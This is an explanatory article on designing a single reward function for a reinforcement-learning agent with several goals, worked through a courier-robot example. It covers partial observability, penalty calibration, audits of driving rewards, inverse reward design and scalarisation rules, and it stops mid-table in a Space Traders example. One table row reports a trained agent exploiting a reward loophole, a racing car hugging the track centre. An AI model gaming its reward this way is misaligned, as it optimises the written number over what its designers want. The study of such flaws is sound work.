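# Designing one reward function for a reinforcement-learning agent with several goals, and why hidden information makes the reward look random

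## What rewards, states and observations are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. After each decision it receives a number, called the reward, and it learns to make the total reward as large as possible. It tries different actions without being shown the right one, and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought higher rewards. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. The rule that sets the rewards is called the reward function. Whoever writes it decides what the program learns to do, and writing it is harder when the program has several goals.

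Most of the field's vocabulary appears in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook. The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number.

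Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of the environment, and so is the calculation of the reward, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot. The agent may know exactly how the reward is calculated, but because the reward defines its task, Sutton and Barto assume that the agent cannot set it at will.

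### A courier robot and its numbers

Take a robot that carries parcels around an office building. Its designer has settled on three outcomes that matter:

| Event | Reward | Ends the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| On-time delivery | +10 | yes |
| Collision | −50 | yes |
| Energy use, on every step | −0.1 | no |

An episode is one run, from picking up a parcel to one of the two endings. The energy penalty also applies on the last step, so the reward is 9.9 for a step that completes a delivery and −50.1 for a step with a collision. Nothing else affects the reward. The state includes the robot's position and speed, the people and furniture nearby, the parcel's destination and the time left before the deadline. The actions include driving forward, turning and waiting.

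A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training changes those probabilities. For example, "brake whenever someone is within two metres" could be part of a policy.

The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later ones usually discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

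The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. For the courier it is 0.99, so each step of delay takes 1% off a reward's value. Suppose the robot delivers its parcel on the third step. The rewards are −0.1, −0.1 and 9.9, and the return is

−0.1 + 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.9801 × 9.9 ≈ 9.50.

A roundabout route that reaches the same door on step 20, still on time, has a return of about 6.44. Roughly half of the reduction comes from extra energy use and half from discounting. A collision on the third step gives a return of about −49.30.

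A robot that parks in a corner and never moves again receives a reward of −0.1 per step forever, but its return is only −0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = −10. For any γ below 1, the entire future is worth at most 1 / (1 − γ) times the largest reward, which is 100 times for the courier. *Decision Processes*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, also interprets γ as the probability that the agent keeps going. Under this interpretation, 0.99 means a 1% chance at every step that something outside the task stops the run.

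The same policy can lead to different runs, so the agent's goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs. If the three-step route has a one-in-ten chance of a collision on the last step, its expected return is 0.9 × 9.50 + 0.1 × (−49.30), or about 3.62, which is lower than the slow route's if the slow route is safe.

### Where chance enters

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the possible rewards and one function that describes how the environment behaves:

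p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, when the agent takes action a in state s.

For a given s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 over all the pairs of s′ and r. It is easy to read past what this notation allows. The next state and the reward come out of one joint draw, and nothing in the definition requires the reward to be the same every time. Many texts write the reward as a plain function R(s, a), which looks like a fixed price list. Often that function is only the average,

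r(s, a) = Σ r · p(s′, r | s, a), summed over all s′ and r.

An action's reward can vary because the next state varies. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a robot on a 10-by-10 grid that moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Bumping into the outer wall gives a reward of −1. If the robot is beside the wall and tries to move directly away from it, it still bumps into the wall with probability 0.1, so the reward is usually 0, sometimes −1, and −0.1 on average. The next state shows whether the robot bumped, because bumping leaves it in the same place.

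The reward can also vary when the next state is the same. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot collects empty drink cans and earns 1 for each. Its state is only its battery level, high or low. A search can start and end with a high battery whether the robot finds one can or four. The example uses only the expected number of cans, which is enough to calculate the expected return.

Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as a random variable with its own probability distribution for each state and action. The mean is the only feature of each distribution that affects the expected return. If an independent, fair coin toss set the courier's energy charge to either 0.05 or 0.15 at each step, the best policy would be the same as with a steady charge of 0.1.

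An MDP does require these probabilities to depend only on the current state and action. This is called the Markov property, and it means that once the current state and action are known, earlier ones don't help to predict the next state and reward. Sutton and Barto treat it as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the courier's state included its position but not its speed, the property would fail, because knowing where the courier was a moment ago would help to predict whether it stops before the glass door. Adding the speed to the state fixes this. The same test applies to the reward. Whether a delivery is on time depends on the clock, so the state must also include the time left.

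### What the agent gets to see

A real robot usually receives an observation, such as a camera image and some wheel readings, rather than the whole state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes the state of the world, the observation it produces, and the agent's internal state, which the agent updates after each observation and uses to choose its next action. In an MDP the observation reveals the state of the world, so one symbol can stand for all three. Much of the literature uses s throughout, and a newcomer can easily miss that this assumes the agent observes the full state, which is a strong assumption.

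A hidden variable is a part of the state that affects the reward or the future but is missing from the observation. One example is a person walking towards the other side of a blind corner. The deadline would be another if the dispatch office didn't send it to the robot. The same delivery to the same door would then earn the bonus on some days and not on others, and the reward would look random given the robot's observations. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the example of an online shop that suggests products. The shop can observe the contents of the basket but, for privacy reasons, may not be able to observe the customer's age or gender.

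A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models cases where the agent can't observe the full state. It keeps everything in the MDP and adds a set of possible observations, with a rule for how likely each one is. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for these problems into artificial intelligence from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics.

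The simplest way to act in a POMDP is with a memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation. An agent with a memory can instead maintain a belief state, its probability distribution over the possible states given all it has seen and done. *Partial Observability*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with an example from Sutton and Barto. An agent can move left or right among four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with the goal in cell 2. It can observe only whether it is at the goal. On reaching the goal it lands at random in cell 0, 1 or 3, so its belief is (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). It moves right and does not see the goal, so it cannot have started in cell 1. It must now be in cell 1, having come from cell 0, or still in cell 3 against the wall, and its belief is (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). It moves right again and still sees no goal. Its belief becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), so it now knows it is in cell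 3, even though neither observation looked informative.

To update its belief, the agent works out where its action would have taken it from every state it considers possible, then reweights the resulting states by how well they fit the new observation. The resulting belief contains everything in the history that an optimal decision needs. Formally, the POMDP becomes a fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs (*Belief-State Engine*, 2026). Solving that MDP exactly is extremely hard when the number of steps is finite, and no algorithm can do it in every case when the number is infinite, so practical systems approximate the solution.

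### Several goals, and several things that matter

"An agent with several goals" is an ambiguous phrase, and the literature has separate names for its two meanings.

A multi-goal agent receives different goals at different times, as when the courier's parcel is for room 12 on one run and room 40 on the next. In the usual setup, which *A tale of two goals* (2025) describes, each episode begins with a starting state and a goal g, and the agent observes the pair (s, g) at each step. The reward also depends on the goal, so it is written R(s, a, g). *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) uses a simple version that gives a reward of 1 when the agent is within a small distance of g and 0 otherwise. The paper also shows that if the goal counts as part of the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP in which actions change s but not g. This only works if the agent's inputs include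 g. If the designer leaves it out, the goal becomes a hidden variable, and the courier has to guess which room the parcel is for.

In a multi-objective task, the agent has several goals at once. The courier has to be punctual, safe and economical on every trip, and these goals conflict, since driving faster saves time but makes collisions more likely. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) defines such a task as an MDP whose reward is a vector, with one number per objective. For the step on which the courier delivers, that vector would be (10, 0, −0.1). The vector doesn't determine whether a quick, risky trip is better than a slow, careful one, so someone has to specify the trade-off between the objectives.

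A common way to give an agent several goals is to combine them in a composite reward. In the notation of *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a function f takes several components, such as task progress, control cost and smoothness of movement, and a setting ψ (psi) that specifies how to combine them, and returns one number. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single fixed ψ, while multi-objective and multi-task learning can both be seen as considering a set of ψ values.

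The courier is a multi-goal agent with a multi-objective task, and one formula has to serve for both:

R = 10 · D(g) − 50 · C − 0.1

Here D(g) is 1 on the step that completes an on-time delivery to destination g and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 on a collision and 0 otherwise. The destination changes from run to run while the weights stay put, so a mistake in the −50 affects every trip to every room. A single reward function like this, which scores everything the agent does across all its goals, is a global reward function. (In work on several agents at once, "global reward" usually means something else, a reward that a whole team shares, as in what Murphy lists as common-reward games.)

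### The assumption behind a single number

Putting parcels, people and electricity on one scale assumes that a single scale can measure them all. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis, which *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

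Researchers do not treat the reward hypothesis as settled. Abel and colleagues found tasks that no memoryless reward, meaning one based on the current state alone, can express, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's dogmas. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that it holds for memoryless rewards if and only if the preferences behind the goal obey five axioms, one of which is that any two outcomes can be compared. One of the paper's test cases is a larger version of the courier problem, an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A designer who writes down the table with +10, −50 and −0.1 accepts the hypothesis for the courier.

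Bowling and colleagues also distinguish two possible sources of reward. The agent may be able to compute the reward from its own observations, or it may come from a designer who has their own preferences and may observe more than the agent does. In practice, it often comes from the designer. For example, a dispatcher who checks the recipient's signature to decide whether a parcel arrived on time scores the robot on something its cameras never recorded.

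## Deciding which outcomes count and what each is worth

Someone had to choose the three outcomes in the courier's table and the number for each. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, Bradley Knox of the University of Texas at Austin writes that there are no best practices for this yet, but he outlines a possible process. The designer picks the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, writes a formula with an adjustable number for each, and adjusts the numbers until the formula ranks results the way people do. An evaluation follows, and the designer may go back a step at any point after learning something new.

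### Whose interests, and which outcomes

Outcomes are good or bad for someone, so the designer must first decide whose interests count. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists passengers, taxi firms, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and society at large. The weight each group deserves, the paper adds, may vary by region. The courier's deliveries affect the sender, the recipient, people walking the corridors and whoever pays for repairs. If the dispatch office alone sets the collision penalty, the penalty will probably reflect damage to the robot and lost parcels, but not injuries to people in the corridors.

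First lists tend to mix outcomes, such as delivering on time, with methods, such as keeping to the right or slowing down near doors. Knox and colleagues summarize the advice of two standard textbooks as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." A designer who rewards keeping right assumes that it is always best, which is false when someone has left a ladder on that side.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) give a procedure for replacing methods with outcomes. The designer asks why each method matters, writes down the answer, and asks again until the answers cover what the task is for. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "save time", "avoid tolls" becomes "save money", and "drive smoothly" becomes "spare the passengers discomfort".

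No sensor measures discomfort directly, so the designer next needs a measurable proxy for it. Even simple outcomes can be hard to measure well. Knox and colleagues consider measuring progress by the share of the route completed, but this gives a taxi that always stops halfway the same score as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest. They would rather ride in the second. The courier's designer avoids this problem by rewarding only completed deliveries, since a parcel left halfway down the corridor is useless.

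A list of measurements usually needs pruning because some of them overlap. To prune it, Shi and Knox draw a graph of which measurements cause which. A measurement counts as covered if it is in the reward or if all of its direct causes are covered, and a standard network-flow algorithm finds the minimum-weight set that covers everything. However, the resulting reward can end up rewarding methods instead of outcomes. For example, speed and distance from people are among the causes of a collision, and a reward built on those two trains the robot to drive slowly and keep away from people. If the robot can detect a collision, penalizing the collision itself is safer.

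### Outcomes left out or counted twice

A designer who leaves an outcome out of the reward function has in effect valued it at zero. The return is a sum, so an outcome with no term adds nothing to it, however well or badly things go. The agent can therefore gain by sacrificing any amount of that outcome for a small gain in one that is rewarded. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that earns reward for progress, with no term for passenger experience. It may well learn to accelerate and brake hard.

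The courier's table has a gap of this kind. It omits late delivery, so a late parcel earns nothing. Once the deadline has passed, the best the robot can do is avoid collisions, so it has no reason to deliver the parcel. Most recipients would rather have a parcel late than never. A designer who agrees with them needs to add a row, perhaps +4 for a late delivery.

Double-counting distorts the reward in the other direction. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a reward function penalises both collisions and repair costs, so it counts damage to the car twice. Deleting either term would leave a gap, because the collision penalty also covers injured people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to objects and repairs, and then dropping the repairs part. For the courier, suppose that 20 of the 50 points already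 stood for repairs, and the maintenance team adds its own penalty of 20. The total penalty for a collision is now 70 points, though nobody chose that figure.

### Ranking whole runs

People struggle to put consistent numbers on how good a run was, but they can often say which of two runs was better. The comparison has to be between whole runs, because the agent maximises the return. In a study that Knox describes, 83% of experts instead set rewards by ordering states from best to worst. Suppose the courier's designer considers standing outside the right door a good state and gives it 1 point per step. A robot that waits there forever collects 0.9 per step after the energy penalty, which at a discount of 0.99 adds up to 90, compared with 10 for a delivery.

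Comparing two runs is also a simple way to test a reward function. If everyone agrees that one run is better, that run should have the higher return. Knox's slides show a car that earns +1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 when it then crashes, for a total of 3. A car that stays parked gets 0, so this reward function ranks crashing above staying parked.

The courier's rewards of 10 for a delivery, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a collision pass this test, at least if energy is ignored. Knox uses the same three numbers for a car, as does *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025). Both then add a drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so an agent that maximizes expected return would drive, although most people would leave the car parked.

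Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score. When there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The four outcomes success, gamble, parked and crash make six pairs. The two rankings differ only on gamble and parked, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

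Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for a small game about finding food and water. They picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. However, the "expert" ranking behind the score came from the game's own performance measure, so it contained no human mistakes, and the practitioners didn't have to write a reward function from scratch.

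People can compare runs that never took place, which matters when some of them are crashes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) presents EARS, a method that learns a reward function from preferences between imagined runs. In three test domains, its functions came closer to the true reward than functions that a language model wrote directly. They also matched or beat functions from methods that use real runs. A language model can supply the preferences from a written description of the task, but what that description should include remains an open question.

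### Setting the price of a collision

The gamble can also be used to find the right number. Take three results, A, B and C, from worst to best, where B is what happens if the agent does nothing risky. Some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The probability p of getting C in that mixture is called the indifference point, and it satisfies

G(B) = p · G(C) + (1 − p) · G(A),

where G is the return. For the courier, A is a collision, B is staying parked and C is a delivery. Ignoring energy and discounting,

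0 = p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−50)

60p = 50

p = 5/6.

If a delivery earns +10 and a collision −50, a policy that delivers five parcels and then has a collision on the sixth trip is worth the same as staying parked, and any slightly safer policy is worth more. A designer might well choose −50 because a collision feels about five times as bad as a delivery is good, but the same designer is very unlikely to accept one collision in six trips.

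It is better to start from the risk. The designer asks the stakeholders at what collision rate, q, they would rather leave the robot parked, and solves for the penalty L:

(1 − q) × 10 − q × L = 0

L = 10 × (1 − q) / q.

For one collision in 10,000 trips, L = 10 × 0.9999 / 0.0001 = 99,990.

| Highest acceptable collision rate | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 trips | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 |
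| 1 in 10,000 | 99,990 |

The same formula puts a figure on the double-counted repair bill. A penalty of 70 corresponds to one collision in eight trips.

Ignoring energy makes the courier look more cautious than it is. Under its full reward function, a parked robot loses 0.1 per step forever, for a return of −10, so refusing a dangerous trip also carries a penalty. The three-step route had a return of 9.50 with a delivery and −49.30 with a collision. If p is the probability of a delivery, setting p × 9.50 + (1 − p) × (−49.30) equal to −10 gives p ≈ 0.67. The robot therefore does better to set off than to stay parked even if nearly one trip in three ends in a collision, which is about twice the risk it would accept without the small energy penalty.

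Only the ratio between the numbers matters here, so 99,990 against 10 is the same trade-off as 9,999 against 1. Some learning algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range, which can change that ratio. Knox's slides include a warning about this, with the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the range is −1 to 1, the rewards become −1 and +1, and the acceptable collision rate becomes one in two.

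People may not give a sensible answer when asked directly for an acceptable collision rate. Shi and Knox ask a series of "would you rather" questions, choosing each one so that either answer rules out a large share of the remaining possibilities. One question might be whether you would rather leave the robot parked or accept one collision in 1,000 trips. Answering "parked" rules out every penalty below 9,990. Shi and Knox prove that the number of questions stays manageable as the number of outcomes grows, but they did not test the method on people.

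Another option is to price every outcome in a currency, as Knox and colleagues suggest. They were surprised to find that some of the hard cases already have prices. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that government agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death. Other outcomes are harder to price. Breaking the law, for example, can lead to fines, hours in court or time in jail, and there is no obvious way to convert between them.

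### What published driving rewards allow

To see how well specialists design reward functions, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that apply reinforcement learning to driving. They examined ten of them in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. They also set out eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is a warning that there may be one.

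| Check | Sign of trouble | In the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms reward a way of driving, with no assurance that this is harmless | 13 of 19 had shaping terms |
| Mismatched preferences | A run that people agree is worse has the higher return | 7 of 9 |
| Undesired risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people accept | All 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case: a racing car that hugged the centre of the track |
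| Missing attributes | An outcome that people want has no term | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the agent did well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward function, discount, ending conditions or step length | 9 of 10 |

Shaping terms are additions meant to speed up learning, such as a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for changing lanes.

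For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven the crashing car had the higher return. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is one of the seven. By their account, it gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crashing car has a return of 501 and the parked car has 0.

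Arriving safely is still the best result under the CARLA function, with a return of 1,003 for a completed trip, so an agent trained on it shouldn't learn to crash on purpose. But the function gives the agent almost no reason to turn down a dangerous trip.

The other two reward functions rank the parked car above the crash, so they have indifference points. One, for crossing junctions with a blocked view, resembles the courier's. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for a collision. The indifference point is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83, or about one collision in six attempts, the same as the courier's. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this comes to one collision every 0.11 km. For the other function, which is for driving through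 crowds, the indifference point is one collision every 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk teenager crashes. They took the crash rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to account for drunkenness. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as this estimate would count as acceptable.

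Although these figures depend on guesses about route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine papers is about a racing video game, where road safety hardly applies, a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

A practical reason to keep penalties low is that a large one can stop the agent from learning. Suppose the courier robot is still untrained and has a collision on one trip in five. With a penalty of 99,990, its expected return for setting off is about −19,990, against −10 for staying parked. Staying parked is the better choice at that stage, so the learning algorithm will train the robot not to move, and it won't get the practice it needs to learn to drive.

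Knox and colleagues take this objection seriously but argue that a more lenient reward function is the wrong solution. How large a penalty an agent can learn under depends on how well it drives, so a penalty that suits a beginner is too low once the agent improves. The true reward function defines the task, so it shouldn't change with the agent's skill. They propose starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The argument is sound, but they tested neither remedy and leave a demonstration to future work.

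### Treating the written reward as evidence

Everything so far relies on the designer getting the numbers right, but in *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume the designer will get some of them wrong. Their agent treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, whereas an ordinary agent treats it as the definition of its task. To interpret that evidence, their agent takes into account which situations the designer had in mind when writing the function.

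The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well where they test them. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, w* the weights that would capture what the designer really wants, and M the training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ]),

where φ counts what happens on a run (steps on grass, say, or targets reached), and the average is over the runs that w̃ leads to in M. The number β stands for how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each candidate w*, given the w̃ on the page. An exact calculation is out of reach in most cases, since it would mean working out the behaviour that every possible written reward leads to, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations.

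The test case is a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, so they write a reward function and test it on a map of dirt and grass. The world where the robot is deployed also contains lava, which the designer forgot. On the test map, a reward function that punishes lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores or even rewards it, so the designer's choice of reward function is no evidence of whether lava is good or bad. The agent therefore treats the value of lava as uncertain, plans for the worst of the plausible reward functions, and goes around the lava.

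In the experiments, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The other robots' inference became harder because the behaviour they reasoned from now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

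A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, even things that would be good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The method also can't find the true reward function unless something close to it is among the candidates.

Inverse reward design offers the courier some protection against a carelessly chosen penalty of −50. If the designer tested the robot only in empty corridors, penalties of −50 and −99,990 would have led to the same deliveries by the same routes. An agent using inverse reward design would therefore treat the two as about equally likely, and would drive through a crowded lobby as if the larger penalty might be the real one.

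The same idea can make the designer's job easier. When one reward function has to work in several environments, a change that fixes the agent's behavior in one often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate function for each environment, and treat each one as evidence about a single true reward. In their main user studies, on grid worlds and a robot arm, this took 51% less time on average than writing one function for everything, and the shortfall from the best possible result in new environments was 70% smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features that matter, and largely disappeared when each contained them all.

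### How well non-experts write rewards

Many people with a stake in the courier have never written a reward function, so it seems natural to let them state a goal, such as "the parcel is in room 12", and leave the numbers to engineers. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested whether goals are easier to get right. They recruited 30 people online, most of whom had never taken a course on AI. Half the participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and a reward function (a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts are true). A reward function counted as correct if the best policy under it reproduced the video.

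Rani and colleagues found that 46.7% of the reward functions people wrote were correct, compared with only 17.8% of the goals. They had expected the goals to be correct more often. The usual mistake with goals was to include an intermediate step. For example, people wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, when in the video it had put the suitcase down by the end. A reward table can include such a step, but a goal that includes it is impossible to reach.

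The gap largely closed in two follow-ups. When the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of reward functions right. When another 15 people scored facts alone, without actions, both figures were 67%. The other half of the original group did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos matched a given goal or reward function, and were right more than 90% of the time with both.

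Participants still took longer to write a reward than a goal, averaging 149 seconds against 82, and most said that goals were easier. The samples were small, and each task had only six or seven facts. The tasks also involved no chance, so no one had to decide how much risk of a collision a delivery is worth.

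## Combining several goals into one number

The courier's reward function multiplies each outcome by a weight and adds up the results. Any rule that turns several scores into one number is called a scalarisation, and the weighted sum is the most common one. A designer may need a different one, because some reasonable preferences don't match any choice of weights.

### What a weighted sum can't pick out

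In its usual form, which *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) follows, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

If collisions and energy use count as negative scores, the courier's weights are 10, 50 and 0.1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 60.1, gives about 0.166, 0.832 and 0.002, which add up to 1. This does not change which policies score highest.

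A weighted sum is attractive mainly because it turns the task into an ordinary MDP, so every standard learning algorithm applies. Weighting the rewards at each step gives the same result as weighting the totals at the end.

To see the limitation, suppose the courier serves two wings of the building, each with ten parcels a day, and has three policies available. The first delivers every east-wing parcel on time and no others, giving (10, 0). The second does the reverse, giving (0, 10). The third loses time going back and forth and delivers four parcels to each wing, giving (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available policy does at least as well on both counts and better on one.

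For the balanced policy to come out best, its score of 4w₁ + 4w₂ would have to be at least 10w₁ and also at least 10w₂. Adding these two conditions gives

8(w₁ + w₂) ≥ 10(w₁ + w₂),

which is false for any non-negative weights unless both are zero.

The same result can be seen on a graph with parcels for the east wing on one axis and parcels for the west wing on the other. All the points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. Raising the score moves the line outwards, and the best policy is the last one it touches. The segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), so the balanced policy at (4, 4) lies in a dent behind it, called a concave region of the Pareto front. The last policy the line touches is therefore always at one of the two ends. If the balanced policy had managed six parcels per wing, it would have been in front of the segment and would have been the best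 policy under equal weights.

A designer who sees this may well mistake it for a tuning problem. The robot ignores the west wing, so the designer raises w₂. The robot's behavior doesn't change until w₂ exceeds w₁, and then it ignores the east wing instead.

Other rules do favour the balanced policy:

| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 |
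| Smaller of the two numbers | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| Product of the two numbers | 0 | 0 | **16** |
| East-wing deliveries, provided the west wing gets at least 3 | ruled out | 0 | **4** |

The Nash social welfare function is based on multiplying the users' rewards together, and is one of the non-linear rules researchers use when a system has to treat several users fairly.

### Thresholds, constraints and strict priority

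The last rule in the table sets a threshold on one goal and maximises another. In a constrained MDP, for example, the agent maximises the expected sum of one reward while keeping the expected sums of others within limits. This is useful because people often think in limits. The courier's designer could write "at most one collision in 10,000 trips" without converting it into a penalty of 99,990. However, the penalty rewards every further reduction in risk, whereas the limit gives the robot no reason to become safer once it is met.

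Limits also lead to preferences that look odd when chance is involved. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained MDPs can break two of their five axioms, and a version of the argument works for the courier. Suppose the limit is a collision on 1% of trips. A slow policy delivers 60 parcels per 100 trips with no collisions, and a fast one delivers 90 but has collisions on 1.5% of trips. The slow policy is preferred because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot stays parked on a random half of its trips under either policy. The fast policy then has collisions on 0.75% of trips, which is allowed, and delivers 45 parcels per 100 trips to the slow policy's 30, so the fast policy is now preferred. This breaks the axiom of independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

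Ranking policies by the 1% limit also violates continuity, the axiom that guarantees a break-even mixture like the indifference point used to decide how much a collision should count. Staying parked ranks below the slow policy and above the fast one, so continuity requires some mixture of slow and fast trips to be exactly as good as staying parked. No such mixture exists. If at least a third of the trips are slow, the mixture meets the limit and delivers 60 parcels or more, which is far better than none. If fewer are slow, it breaks the limit and ranks below staying parked.

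Under strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, the agent compares policies on the most important goal and considers the next goal only to break ties. This suits a designer who refuses to give up any safety for speed. With safety ranked first, however, the courier robot would never leave, because every trip carries some small risk of a collision that staying parked avoids. A common compromise is thresholded lexicographic ordering, in which safety has priority only until it reaches a set level.

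Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that a single number can't represent strict priority. Suppose every combination of collision rate and delivery rate had its own number. Each collision rate would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all its combinations, and the stretches could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. Fractions can be listed one by one, but the possible collision rates can't, so there are too many rates for each to have its own stretch. With a finite list of policies, a large enough penalty produces the same ranking as strict priority, but the designer has to know the policies to know how large is enough.

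### Averaging first or scoring first

Suppose the courier tosses a coin each morning, serving only the east wing on heads and only the west wing on tails. Over many days this policy averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) for both wings. Whether it is the better policy depends on when the designer applies the rule.

Take the rule that scores a result by the smaller of its two numbers. If the designer averages the days first, the coin-tossing policy scores 5 and the balanced one 4. If the designer scores each day first and then averages, the coin-tossing policy scores 0, because one wing gets nothing every day, and the balanced one still scores 4. With f for the rule and G for the list of returns, the two quantities are

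f(E[G]), the scalarised expected return, and

E[f(G)], the expected scalarised return.

A weighted sum gives the same value whether outcomes are averaged before or after scoring, so the order matters only with non-linear rules. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) give an example of each order in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*. A commuter who wants to spend less time travelling can average first, since a rare bad day matters little. A patient weighing a cure against its side effects gets one course of treatment and doesn't benefit from a good average over other patients, so scoring has to come first.

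The coin toss also partly solves the problem of the dent. If random mixtures are acceptable, weighted sums can find the policies at the ends of the segment, and mixing those gives the best average. The dent remains a problem in some applications, where a robot must do the same thing every time.

Non-linear rules also have a practical drawback. Rewards no longer simply add up, so the value of an action depends on what the agent has already collected. Under the smaller-number rule, a courier that has delivered four parcels to the east wing and none to the west gains nothing from a fifth delivery to the east. The agent therefore needs the running totals as part of its input.

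### Space Traders

Even with running totals, chance can defeat a standard algorithm. Ding and colleagues tested this on Space Traders, a task with two decisions. A ship flies from planet A to planet B with a delivery, then flies back with the payment. For each leg the agent picks one of three actions:

| Action | A to B: success, average time | B to A: success, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
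| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

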